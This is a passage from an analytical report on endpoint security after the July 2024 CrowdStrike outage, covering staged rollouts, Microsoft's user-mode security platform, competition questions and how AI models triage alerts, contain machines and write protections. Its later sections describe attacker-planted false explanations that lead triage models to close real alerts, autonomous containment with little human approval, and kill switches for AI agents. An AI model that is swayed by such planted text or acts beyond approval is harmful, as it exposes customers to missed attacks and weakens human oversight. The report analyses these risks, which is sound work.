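Customers' choices can upset that mix. CrowdStrike now lets them decide where and when content updates arrive, so a bank can hold its payment servers back until an update has run elsewhere. Microsoft likewise suggests putting less valuable machines in the early rings for Defender's monthly updates. This makes sense for each customer, but if they all do it, the early rings will contain few important servers. A fault that affects only those servers would stay hidden until late in the rollout.

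A vendor can reduce this problem by testing on its own machines. Microsoft's first ring for the monthly updates includes millions of internal devices, which few of its rivals could match. For Defender's more frequent detection updates, the technical blog inthecloud247 describes an early channel intended for about 10% of a company's machines. With a first group that large, 850,000 machines would have crashed in July 2024, but Microsoft can take more risk with these updates because they change only user-mode components.

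### What slower updates cost

While an update waits in an early ring, customers in later rings lack its protection. CrowdStrike often stresses how fast attackers move, and its announcement of a monitoring service for Defender customers cited breakout times "as fast as 27 seconds". Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. No content update could be written and delivered that quickly, so the first victims of a new attack have to rely on rules they already have. Staging harms customers who are attacked after the vendor has written a rule but before their ring receives it.

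A rough calculation can compare this harm with the benefit. CrowdStrike issued 10 to 12 content updates a day, or about 4,000 a year. If it had kept up that rate for the decade before July 2024, it would have sent about 40,000 updates, one of which crashed 8.5 million machines. Sending that update to 1% of machines first would have prevented about 8.4 million of those crashes, an average of 210 for each of the 40,000 updates. With the two-hour steps in the table, staging would therefore harm more machines than it saved only if the average new rule could stop more than about 44 break-ins an hour.

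Most rules probably stop far fewer than that, which favours staging. But one disaster is a poor basis for estimating how often disasters happen, and a break-in can be much worse than a crash, since the intruder may steal data or spread to the rest of the company. In a fast-moving outbreak, sending the rule to everyone at once could easily be the better choice.

Vendors may therefore want an emergency route that skips the early rings. But they might use it for rules written in a hurry, which are more likely to contain mistakes. Keeping the first ring but shortening the wait would be safer. Even 15 minutes on a few thousand machines would probably have exposed the July fault, though a person or an automatic check would still have needed to be able to stop the rollout immediately.

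Some updates are also getting faster. In late May 2026 Microsoft began delivering updates to Defender's endpoint detection and response software separately from the monthly Windows updates, and it expected to finish the change by the autumn, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026). Microsoft can now improve this software without waiting for the Windows schedule, but a mistake could also reach customers sooner.

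### Staging rules for other vendors

A faulty kernel update from Sophos to all its customers at once could have done as much damage as CrowdStrike's did. In a statement published with Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), Sophos chief executive Joe Levy said the company protected 30 million Windows endpoints. That is close to the middle estimate of CrowdStrike's installed base in 2022, although Sophos earned less than a quarter as much from endpoint products that year.

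Microsoft now regulates these updates through the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for companies that make security products for Windows. Version 3.0 requires members to release updates gradually, in rings, and to monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Members also have to test their incident response plans. CrowdStrike says it meets all the new standards.

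Microsoft's public description doesn't give a maximum size for the first ring or a minimum wait between rings. Without those numbers, customers can't tell whether a vendor's rollout resembles the two-hour schedule or the useless 15-minute one. Publishing the sizes and waits would take little effort and would let customers compare vendors.

Microsoft can enforce the rules through its membership requirements. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, Weston warned that a company that fails to meet them "can't be a partner, which means you don't get access to these systems". He told CRN in another interview that dozens of vendors had complied, while others were taking longer. He also called safe deployment the most important step a vendor can take, whether its software runs in user mode or kernel mode. The July crashes support his view, because updating 1% of machines first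 could have prevented 99% of them without any change to Windows.

### The Windows endpoint security platform

The Windows endpoint security platform is a set of interfaces that give a vendor's user-mode software another way to receive events from Windows and block activity. The software specifies which activity to monitor and what protective actions to take. Microsoft's code then watches for those events, notifies the software and enforces its decisions, so the vendor doesn't need a driver for those tasks.

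If Falcon's interpreter had run in user mode in July 2024, the bad read would normally have crashed one program instead of all of Windows. The machine might have lost some protection for a while, but it could have stayed online and downloaded the corrected file. Tony Anscombe, ESET's chief security evangelist, told the trade publication Channel Dive that the severity "would probably have been very different" in user mode.

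Microsoft says the first release covers file, process, registry and Object Manager events. The Object Manager is the part of Windows that tracks resources such as running programs and controls how other programs access them. Watching it can help a sensor detect an intruder trying to read passwords from another program's memory or shut down the security software.

Network traffic isn't on this list, so a product that inspects the contents of connections may still need its own driver.

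A bad rule can also cause serious trouble from user mode. If a security product blocked a file that Windows needs to start, the machine could fail even though no vendor code had crashed in the kernel. Microsoft's platform has recovery mechanisms designed to restore the system if a security product or one of its rules causes a problem during start-up. Microsoft hasn't explained them in much detail, so it is hard to judge how many failures they would fix.

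The platform became generally available on 17 November 2026, but only on Windows 11 (Noureen, 2026, *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*). It doesn't yet help companies that still use Windows 10 or, apparently, those mainly worried about Windows servers, which were among the hardest hit in July 2024. Vendors also have to adapt their products before customers can benefit.

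| Vendor | Product | Planned availability |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Antivirus Free | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos | Sophos Endpoint | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Defender | First quarter of 2027, in preview |
| ESET | Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne | Singularity | First half of 2027 |
| Trellix | Trellix EDRF | First half of 2027 |
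| TrendAI | Vision One | First half of 2027 |

These dates show when each product will start using the platform, not when its vendor will remove its kernel drivers. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, said the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection Falcon customers already count on". If the code that reads content updates stays in the kernel, a mistake in it could still crash Windows, so whether that code moves matters more to CrowdStrike's customers than whether Falcon supports the platform.

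### Why vendors want to keep their drivers

Vendors have resisted moving completely out of the kernel. ESET said in September 2024 that it was "imperative that kernel access remains an option". Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows design, told Channel Dive that leaving the kernel completely was almost impossible without major re-engineering or weaker products.

While the platform was still in development, Yosifovich argued that user-mode software was notified of new programs too late and communicated more slowly with the operating system. The platform addresses the timing problem by letting user-mode products block activity. The effect on speed will be clearer once customers use these products on busy machines. Anscombe worried that people whose computers slow down will turn protection off, which would be worse for security than an occasional crash.

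Jeff Tang, an independent security consultant, cited the risk of tampering. This objection is strongest for code that doesn't run as a protected service, but a new interface also gives intruders something else to attack.

These objections are good reasons to keep some code in the kernel, but that part can still be small, as Microsoft advises. Anscombe expects a mixture of kernel and user-mode code, with vendors moving simpler features first. This could remove much of the crash risk if the code that changes most often moves early, but very little if it moves last.

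### Repairing a machine that won't start

Microsoft has also developed Quick Machine Recovery, which tries to repair Windows without a technician. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, it enters the Windows Recovery Environment, a small repair system separate from the main copy of Windows. If the failure is widespread, Microsoft can send a fix to affected machines through this environment. For the July failure, the fix could have been an instruction to delete the faulty file.

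The repair system can shorten the time needed to undo a change on machines that have already crashed, which neither staging nor a faster withdrawal can do. However, it still needs a network connection, and Microsoft first has to identify the problem and prepare a fix. A company whose computers all depend on a crashed network server might have to repair that server by hand before the others could recover.

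By April 2025, Microsoft was asking people to try a preview of Quick Machine Recovery (Microsoft, 2025). When it announced the general release two months later, it planned to turn the feature on by default for Windows 11 Home but leave administrators to enable it on Pro and Enterprise. Falcon runs mainly on business computers, so this default would have left out most of the machines that needed it in July 2024. Administrators can simulate a recovery in a Microsoft test mode, and it would be wise to do so before an outage to check that the repair system can connect to the company's network.

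Quick Machine Recovery reduces the harm from other vendors' mistakes by giving Microsoft more access. Microsoft can now change software, including another company's security product, on a computer that can't start. These repairs need the same staging as any other update, because a faulty one could otherwise disable machines whose owners had almost finished fixing them.

### What the software can still do

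Quarantine, containment and remote commands mostly did not depend on a vendor's driver, so they will still work after the move out of the kernel. The new platform also still allows blocking. CrowdStrike already advertises that it can block malicious software packages before their code runs, on macOS as well as on Windows and Linux, and can use the Falcon sensor to remove them from all of a customer's machines.

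The repairs work well against crashes and poorly against the misuse of these powers:

| What goes wrong | Staged rollout | Moving the relevant code to user mode | Quick Machine Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A content file crashes the code that reads it | Fewer machines affected | Windows normally keeps running | Helps if Windows can't start |
| A bad rule blocks a program that a hospital needs | Fewer machines affected | No help | No help if Windows still starts |
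| An administrator contains every laptop by mistake | No help | No help | No help |
| An intruder uses remote commands to delete files | No help | No help | May repair Windows, but can't recover the files |

Staging doesn't help with mistaken or malicious commands because a command from the console isn't a content update. A vendor could apply a similar limit to commands, for example by requiring a second person to approve any command that affects more than 1% of a company's machines. This would slow the response to a fast-spreading attack, so the limit would need an emergency exception, which would have the same drawbacks as an emergency route for updates.

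Permitted actions can also expand without new kernel code. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a clipboard monitor for Defender, meant to stop attacks in which a web page tricks people into copying a harmful command and running it themselves. Microsoft attributes 12.8% of the intrusions it observed in the year to June 2026 to this technique. The monitor, DefenderSessionHelper.exe, can detect the command and clear it from the clipboard before the user pastes it.

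The clipboard monitor is a useful defence, and Microsoft expects its clearing function to reach every device running Defender Antivirus by the end of 2026. Because Defender comes with Windows, Microsoft would gain the ability to clear the clipboard on a very large number of computers within a few months. A mistaken rule could delete harmless text, and moving Defender out of the kernel wouldn't prevent that.

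### Microsoft as platform owner and competitor

Microsoft controls the new platform, sets the rules for vendors, and has the largest share of endpoint security revenue. Weston acknowledged to CRN that Microsoft competes with the companies it is asking to change their products. He argued that Microsoft still wants them to succeed, because a wide choice of products makes Windows more attractive.

That is a real incentive, but Microsoft also gains when a customer drops a rival's product for Defender. John Snyder, who runs the Microsoft reseller Net Friends, told CRN that he could see less need for other companies' security products if Windows and Microsoft's tools became powerful enough. In that case, making Windows safer could also increase Microsoft's lead, even if Microsoft treated every vendor fairly.

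The dispute became public right after the July failure. Brussels Signal's *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage* (2024) reported that a Microsoft spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that, because of an understanding with the European Commission, the company "cannot legally wall off its operating system" as Apple does. The Commission replied that Microsoft had raised no security concerns with it before or after the failure, according to Table.Media's *Microsoft mishap* (2024).

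The understanding is a public undertaking that Microsoft (2009) gave to address competition concerns, without admitting that it had broken the law. One paragraph requires Microsoft to document any Windows interface that its own security products use and make it available to other vendors' security products. If publishing the details would create a security risk, Microsoft can share them privately, but must do so without charging royalties and on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The definition of an interface includes callbacks, such as the notices drivers receive when a program launches.

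The paragraph requires equal treatment. It doesn't mention the kernel or promise anyone permanent access to it. It prevents Microsoft from denying rivals the kernel interfaces that Defender uses, but it doesn't stop Microsoft from following Apple's approach, as long as Microsoft moves every vendor's product out of the kernel, including its own, and gives them all the same replacement. The spokesperson's statement is therefore misleading as an explanation for the failure.

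Computer Weekly's *Why is CrowdStrike allowed to run in the Windows kernel?* reports a different account from David Plummer, a former Windows developer. Citing sources inside Microsoft, he said the company had worked on an advanced interface for security products, but the European commitment had effectively prevented it. This account is second-hand, and it fits the text of the commitment only if Microsoft planned to keep some of the interface's advantages for itself, because the commitment would have allowed an interface open to every vendor. Cost and the need to support old software may better explain why Microsoft took so long.

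It is also unclear whether the undertaking still applies. Microsoft could end it from 16 December 2019 with a year's notice, but its spokesperson described it in 2024 as a current restriction. The Digital Markets Act, a newer law, may matter more. The Commission designated Microsoft as a gatekeeper for Windows under the Act in September 2023, according to a Microsoft compliance report. The Act requires gatekeepers to give outside companies the same access to operating system features as their own services get, but allows them to take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity.

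So far, the timetable doesn't suggest that Microsoft has given Defender a head start. Selected vendors were due to receive a private preview of the platform in July 2025, and Sophos and Bitdefender plan to release products that use it before Defender's version reaches preview. Relations between Microsoft and CrowdStrike, its biggest rival, have also improved. CRN's *5 Big CrowdStrike Launches For Next-Gen SIEM, AI Security* describes several recent collaborations, including a CrowdStrike product that can analyze data from Defender.

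Microsoft's move out of the kernel may be a greater threat to smaller companies than to CrowdStrike. To join the vendor programme, a company must already sell a product with real-time protection, sign a non-disclosure agreement and pass an independent test every year, and Microsoft says it doesn't accept every applicant. A start-up could need the new interfaces to build the product that would qualify it to use them. About 100 companies belong to the programme, but Anscombe told Channel Dive that only a dozen or so were working closely with Microsoft on the platform.

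Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, wrote in a blog post quoted by Computer Weekly that "OS monopolists shouldn't be making the final decisions" about security controls that affect competition. To address this concern, an independent body could check whether vendors stage their updates properly. Microsoft already relies on outside laboratories to test how well vendors' products detect malware, so this would extend an existing arrangement.

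Independent checks wouldn't remove the technical dependence on Microsoft. If the platform failed to report a type of event, every product that relied on it alone could miss the same attack. A separate driver lets a vendor monitor the machine independently, so CrowdStrike's plan to keep kernel protection improves resilience but also has drawbacks.

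## Which decisions AI makes in endpoint security products

Moving a sensor out of the kernel changes where its code runs, but not how the product decides to block a program or disconnect a laptop from the network. In current products, an AI model often makes that decision or recommends it to a person, and it can do so at several points.

A small classifier on the laptop may block the program disguised as an invoice before it runs. If the program runs and the sensor raises an alert, a model in the vendor's cloud may assess whether the threat is real. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools over several steps to pursue a goal, may then investigate and choose to contain the laptop. Later, another model may use what the vendor has learned to write or adjust the rules that protect other customers.

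| Role | What the model reads | What it may do | Who can stop it | Who an error affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the machine | Features of a file or of a program's behaviour | Block or quarantine | Customer, through policies and exceptions set beforehand | Every customer who has the same model and meets the same file |
| Cloud model that sorts alerts | The alert and its context | Close an alert, raise its priority or recommend an action | Customer's analysts, by reviewing verdicts | Usually one customer at a time, though customers share the model |
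| AI agent that responds | Records from machines, accounts and networks | Prepare or carry out response actions | Customer, by requiring approval or changing settings | Normally one customer |
| Model that writes or tunes rules | Attack reports, sensor data and analysts' past decisions | Change what many sensors block | Mainly the vendor, by staging or withdrawing the change | Potentially all customers |

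### Classifiers on the machine

The classifier on the machine gets the least supervision, because it has to return a verdict while Windows holds the program, which leaves no time for anyone to review the decision. Customers can only set limits in advance, for example by having Falcon report a type of behaviour instead of preventing it. The models in SentinelOne's sensor similarly assess files before they run and programs' behaviour afterwards, without waiting for the cloud, and the customer's policy determines whether the sensor stops a threat or only reports it.

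If a classifier mistakes a new version of a popular accounting program for malware, it will block that version on every machine that has it and has blocking turned on. Both the error and its correction can spread faster if the vendor ships the model in a content update, as Sophos does, than in a sensor release, as CrowdStrike does.

CrowdStrike may soon do more of this work on the machine. In *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, Montenegro (2026) lists on-device AI and a redesign of the endpoint software among the themes of the company's September conference.

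### Sorting alerts

A large organisation's sensors raise more alerts than its analysts can read. In February 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) introduced Detection Triage, part of Charlotte AI, its group of AI features in Falcon. For each new endpoint alert, the model gives a priority, a verdict on whether the threat is real and a recommended action. A customer can build an automated workflow that contains a machine when the model returns a certain verdict, but the model doesn't contain machines itself.

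CrowdStrike says these verdicts matched those of the analysts in Falcon Complete, its managed security service, more than 98% of the time. A mistake that the model shares with the analysts therefore counts as a success. The company doesn't say whether the figure covers all alerts or only those where the model was confident.

CrowdStrike also says that triage saves customers more than 40 hours of work a week on average. It estimated this by multiplying the average number of alerts by five minutes, the time Falcon Complete estimates each one takes. At that rate, 40 hours corresponds to about 480 alerts a week. The calculation leaves out any time analysts spend checking the model's work.

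CrowdStrike's researchers have published much more detail about a newer version. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to review an alert at about an hour, twelve times the figure used to calculate the claimed saving of 40 hours. The two estimates may refer to different depths of review, but the claimed saving depends on which one is used.

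The researchers trained a language model on 388,336 Windows alerts that human analysts had labelled, and tested it on 42,686 alerts from a later week. Each alert includes the program that triggered it, the two programs before it in the chain of launches, how common the program is, the severity the sensor assigned to the event, and sometimes analysts' notes on related alerts. The model writes out its reasoning, then classifies the alert as malicious or benign.

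A second model estimates the probability that the first model's verdict is correct, using the alert, the first model's reasoning and the verdict as input. The first model's own estimate isn't useful because, after reasoning its way to a verdict, it assigns nearly as high a probability to wrong verdicts as to right ones.

This probability determines which alerts the system can close without a person. Analysts told the researchers they would be comfortable with automatic closing if 98% of the closed alerts were harmless. The researchers set the probability threshold to reach 98% on two weeks of alerts, but in the final test, on the following week's alerts, only 90.8% of the closed alerts were harmless.

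The drop matters when comparing the new system with the conventional kind, which gives a verdict without reasoning. The published percentages imply these results:

| For every 1,000 harmless alerts in the test week | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts closed | 218 | 648 |
| Real threats closed by mistake | 4 | 66 |

The new system closes three times as many harmless alerts, but also about 17 times as many real threats. A stricter threshold would reduce both numbers. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, a summary for customers, presents the improvement as if both systems had achieved 98% on the test. But Khanna and colleagues report the drop, and recommend monitoring the system and recalibrating it regularly. The threshold for malicious verdicts, which move alerts up the queue, came much closer to its target, achieving 98.9% against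 99%.

Across all the test alerts, including those it was not confident about, the new system was right 82.6% of the time. This is well below the 98% agreement that CrowdStrike advertised in 2025, but the two figures come from different models and probably different sets of alerts. CrowdStrike says its triage is moving toward reasoning, so the test may not show how well the current product works.

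Triage can also come too late to affect what happens on the machine. In one test alert, the sensor had flagged PowerPoint for a technique that intruders use to hide code inside another program. The model classified the activity as benign, an ordinary way for Windows to open PowerPoint, and the second model gave that verdict a probability of 0.99. But the alert's listed outcome was "Parent process was killed", which suggests that the sensor had already acted. Closing the alert would save an analyst some work but would not prevent the interruption.

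### Agents that investigate and respond

In April 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced Agentic Response, a feature that generates and answers the questions an analyst would ask, such as how an intruder got in and which other machines they reached. CrowdStrike also let customers add a large language model to their automated workflows. In its example, the model uses the triage result and the customer's policies to decide whether to contain a device, and writes the messages that notify staff. CrowdStrike calls this "bounded autonomy" because the customer defines what data the model can use and when it may act.

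The customer also chooses the model, and a strong general-purpose model isn't necessarily good at this work. Khanna and colleagues gave 1,000 of their alerts to several general models that hadn't been specially trained for the task. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 53% of the malicious alerts as benign. Newer models may do better, and a customer's own instructions could help. Still, a company that uses a general model to make containment decisions can't assume that CrowdStrike's accuracy figures apply to that model.

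By September 2026, CrowdStrike had announced a system in which several agents work together on one case, each covering an area such as endpoints, user accounts or the network. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the agents produce a shared explanation, show their reasoning and prepare response actions. Customers set the autonomy of each workflow, from requiring a person's approval to "fully autonomous execution". The announcement doesn't distinguish the features customers could already use from those CrowdStrike hadn't yet released.

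CrowdStrike says these agents share a memory across "every agent, investigation, and tenant". A tenant is a separate account on a shared cloud service, usually one customer's. If the memory does cross from one customer to another, an agent that wrongly learned at a bank that an administrator's tool was malicious might lead agents at a hospital to contain machines that use it. But the phrase may refer only to one customer's tenants, since a large company can have several, and CrowdStrike elsewhere describes the memory as covering "the environment", which sounds like a single organisation. The company needs to clarify this, because it determines whether an agent's mistake can affect other customers.

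The argument for letting agents act alone is speed. *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity* (Veiga, 2026) gives CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminal intruders as 29 minutes, and the fastest as 27 seconds. An analyst who is already watching could approve a containment within 29 minutes, but not reliably within 27 seconds, so a company that wants to stop the fastest attacks has to allow some automatic containment.

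CrowdStrike also advertises a median time to containment of one minute in its managed service. The figure means little without knowing whether the time is measured from the break-in, the alert or the decision to respond. The same service allows five minutes for triaging an alert, so if the time is measured from the alert, then in many cases either software orders the containment or an analyst orders it before investigating.

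### Automatic containment in Defender

Microsoft has gone further than CrowdStrike in making automatic containment a standard part of its product. Its automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from endpoints, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies what the attacker controls, and acts during the attack. Microsoft says it uses several kinds of model, including neural networks, decision trees and small language models, but doesn't say which of them makes the final decision.

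Some of its actions take place outside the endpoint, such as disabling an account in the company's directory. Others go through the sensor on the endpoint. Defender can isolate a compromised laptop (this feature is still in preview), or make protected machines refuse connections from a suspicious user or from the network address of a device that has no Defender sensor. The number of machines running Defender therefore understates how many it can affect, because a machine without the software can lose contact with all the machines that have it.

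Microsoft claims a confidence level of "99% or higher" for containment and defines confidence as the precision of its detectors in real use, so at most one in a hundred detections that lead to containment should be a false alarm. Microsoft doesn't publish the number of containments, so readers can't work out how many are false alarms. If there were 50,000 a year, an invented number, up to 500 could be mistaken. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses.

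Microsoft first runs a new detector in audit mode, which shows what the detector would have done, then deploys it gradually. Customers can reverse every action, and Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how to release a device or account from the console. Isolation also ends automatically after a period that Microsoft doesn't specify. These are advantages over the July 2024 failure, when the affected machines couldn't receive instructions.

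Preventing an automated action is harder than reversing it. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five levels of automation that an administrator can choose for a group of devices. Microsoft describes one of them, "Semi - require approval for all folders", as requiring approval for all remediation actions. But it says in its set-up instructions that attack disruption needs no manual approval at the Semi level, although an administrator could reasonably expect the requirement to cover containment. To exempt a group of devices, the administrator has to choose "No automated response", which also turns off the group's other automatic investigation and repair.

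An administrator can exclude particular users, devices or network addresses, although Microsoft advises against it. To opt out completely, the customer has to open a support case and explain why.

Attack disruption requires a subscription such as Defender for Business or Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, so it doesn't cover laptops that have only the free antivirus. It works even when Defender Antivirus is in passive mode, the setting for machines that use another company's antivirus as their main protection. A customer could therefore rely on a rival product to block files while Microsoft's models decide when to cut off the customer's machines.

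### Models that write or tune protections

A model that writes rules for many customers would have the widest effect of the four, and vendors say the least about it. CrowdStrike hasn't said whether AI writes any of Falcon's content updates, even in its written answer to Representative Green.

CrowdStrike is more open about retraining its models, which can have a similar effect. It says that every triage, escalation and remediation action by analysts at Falcon Complete, its managed service, helps train the models behind its AI agents. If the analysts shared a bad habit, such as dismissing alerts from a certain remote-access tool, the models could learn it and apply it for customers who had never used Falcon Complete. CrowdStrike says elsewhere that without continuous evaluation and correction, an agent's accuracy "will inevitably drift". The models therefore need frequent retraining, but each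 round also changes decisions for many customers.

SafeMind, which CrowdStrike (2026) introduced on 1 September, comes closer to writing protections. Its offensive model, Red Tempest, looks for ways to attack a company, and its defensive model, Blue Solano, closes them. Software that CrowdStrike calls harnesses runs both models in a loop so that each improves against the other.

*George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the models attack and deploy protections inside a digital replica of the customer's systems. This is a sensible precaution, because a protection that breaks something in the replica harms nobody. The risk begins when a person or an automated system copies the protection to the real machines. These may run an old or unusual program that the replica lacks and the protection would block. CrowdStrike says the harnesses "can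 autonomously act on risk", but doesn't say whether they can change live machines without approval, or whether a protection developed for one customer can be deployed to others.

CrowdStrike claims that SafeMind has a 29% higher detection rate than leading general models and open-source alternatives, fixes problems six times faster, and costs 99% less. It doesn't name the other models or describe the test. It's also unclear whether the 29% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the other models' detection rate were 50%, SafeMind's would be 64.5% in the first case and 79% in the second.

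Microsoft's newest example is vulnerability shielding, which entered preview in November 2026. It protects a machine with a known flaw until the customer installs the permanent fix. Microsoft says the AI considers recent attacks and the customer's systems, then chooses the narrowest protection that will work. During an attack, it applies controls without waiting for a person. Because it makes a separate choice for each organisation, a bad choice should affect only one customer. But a newly discovered flaw in a popular server program could lead it to make the same bad choice at thousands of organisations within hours.

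An earlier feature, predictive shielding, hardens machines that an attacker seems likely to target next. One of its measures guards against restarts into safe mode, which ransomware uses to get around security software. Technicians also needed safe mode to repair machines in July 2024, so this measure could conceivably interfere with a repair during an attack. Microsoft says security teams can turn the hardening off with one click.

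### Shutting down customers' AI agents

Security software also increasingly controls other companies' AI. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian finds AI agents running inside an organisation and shuts down those that the security team hasn't approved, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). The sensor can therefore stop a new kind of program, which a business may depend on as much as it depends on its staff.

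On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike added an AI Kill Switch to Guardian. It lets a security team block an agent's requests to its AI model at a gateway, the server that carries them, so the agent can't work out its next step. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike also plans to terminate agents on the endpoint but has given no date. Until then, a script that the agent has already started could keep running, and the switch can't stop an agent that doesn't use a connected gateway.

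The switch is for agents that customers deploy. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it would also stop Charlotte AI or SafeMind, the agents most likely to have permission to contain machines.

In its announcement of Guardian, CrowdStrike (2026) also claims that its software is on "hundreds of millions of devices". That is several times the 20 to 66 million machines estimated from its 2022 revenue. With 200 million devices, the $5.25 billion of yearly subscriptions would come to about $26 per device, even if customers bought only endpoint protection. That is much less than CrowdStrike is reputed to charge. The company doesn't define a device, and its number may include phones or short-lived virtual machines, so the claim isn't a good reason to discard the revenue estimate. If these devices are all computers running Falcon today, an error in a shared model could reach far more machines than the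 July 2024 update did.

### Default permissions

Many organisations will keep whatever settings a product has when they install it, so the defaults largely determine how often AI acts without approval.

| Product | Can it act on machines without a person's approval? | Starting setting | How the customer can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender attack disruption | Yes | On for eligible customers, who have to opt out | Exclusions, "No automated response" or a support case |
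| Defender vulnerability shielding (preview) | Yes, during an attack | On | Not stated in the announcement |
| Charlotte AI Detection Triage | Only through a workflow that the customer builds | No containment without such a workflow | Change the workflow |
| Charlotte AI agents | Yes, if the customer allows it | Not stated | Require approval in each workflow |
| SafeMind | Unclear for live machines | Not stated | Not stated |

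Microsoft's defaults favour action and CrowdStrike emphasises customer choice, but the two may differ less in practice than this suggests. A CrowdStrike customer might start from a ready-made workflow, and the company doesn't say what level of autonomy these workflows have. It also doesn't say which response actions an agent can take at the highest level, or whether they include running scripts.

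Neither company's descriptions of these products mention a maximum number of machines that the AI can contain before a person has to approve.

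## How mistakes differ when a model makes the decision

Security software can do damage by mistaking harmless files for threats, even when no AI agent chooses the action and the vendor's driver doesn't crash. Mistakes in ordinary detection rules caused a McAfee update to disable Windows computers in 2010 and a Microsoft update to delete shortcuts in 2023.

### Two bad rules

On 21 April 2010, McAfee sent its business customers virus definition file 5958, a content update meant to catch the virus W32/Wecorl.a. On Windows XP Service Pack 3, the file also matched svchost.exe, a genuine Windows program that runs many background services, and McAfee's software tried to quarantine or delete it. Computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, as Krebs on Security (2010) reported that day.

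McAfee had recently changed its testing environment, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* reported that the company told customers its tests had not covered Service Pack 3 together with version 8.7 of its business product. The fault apparently also required a scan setting that was off by default, according to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010).

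McAfee said the update had affected less than half of 1% of its business customers, but refused to say how many machines that was. Some outsiders guessed up to 300,000, which is 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed. The two percentages may match only by coincidence, because one customer can have five machines and another 50,000. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* describes a US multinational where 50,000 PCs kept restarting, and Dark Reading reports 17,000 affected PCs at a Swedish telephone company and 10,000 in Swedish local government. A third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating non-trauma patients in their emergency rooms.

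McAfee withdrew the file the same day, but a technician had to repair each machine by hand. At an estimated 30 minutes each, 300,000 machines would have taken 150,000 hours. McAfee's central management tool had helped spread the bad file quickly. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explained that the tool couldn't undo the damage because the affected machines had lost their network connection.

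Microsoft's mistake was milder. On 13 January 2023, four Defender content updates contained faulty logic for a rule meant to stop Office macros from calling Windows functions. Defender deleted shortcuts from Start menus and taskbars, but the programs themselves mostly stayed on the machine. According to Microsoft's own account, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), only customers who had set the rule to block lost anything. Microsoft hasn't published the number of affected machines.

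Microsoft had released a corrected update by 18:03 UTC that day, according to a copy of its final notice on the status page of AppRiver, a cloud services company. The update stopped further deletions but didn't restore the deleted shortcuts. Microsoft's first recovery script recreated shortcuts for only 33 popular programs, as TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows* reported. Ten days after the failure, Microsoft was on version 5.0 of the script.

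### What a model adds

McAfee could have caught its error by testing one more combination of Windows and its own product. Engineers can list the Windows versions they support, but not all the harmless programs that a machine-learning classifier will evaluate.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how badly a classifier can fail on unfamiliar programs. Canale trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on malicious and harmless Windows files. MalConv wrongly flagged as malicious 0.09% of harmless test files made with the same build tools as the harmless training files, and 29.9% of those made with a set of build tools left out of training.

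A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because MalConv gave 18% of the unfamiliar harmless files a score above 0.999 out of 1. It had partly learned to recognise the tools used to build a file instead of signs of malware. Another model, which used features of a file's structure, misclassified few of the same files. The failure is therefore avoidable, but ordinary tests did not reveal it.

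A classifier can also get worse without changing, because the software around it changes. Canale set one model's threshold to give one false alarm per 1,000 harmless files. In the worst later month, the model gave about six per 1,000.

Updating a model can cause larger shifts. Canale trained a small language model to triage alerts, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Before the reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about kinds of attack it hadn't seen. Afterward, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six separate runs. In another experiment, where training covered every kind of attack in the test, the same method cut wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. A vendor that tested only on familiar attacks could have mistaken the update for an improvement and released it.

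A model's mistakes may also be harder to reproduce. One of Google's smaller models gave the same verdicts when Canale repeated a run of 169 alerts, but Gemini 4 didn't always, even with its randomness setting at zero.

Attackers control some of the text that a triage model reads. Canale found that plausible but false explanations in this text could lead models to close alerts about real attacks.

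A model that serves many customers can make the same mistake for all of them. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, marked genuine Adobe emails as spam for about 50 hours in April 2025 because they resembled spam. The day after Microsoft fixed that problem, a model in the same service began marking Gmail messages as spam and continued until early May, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025).

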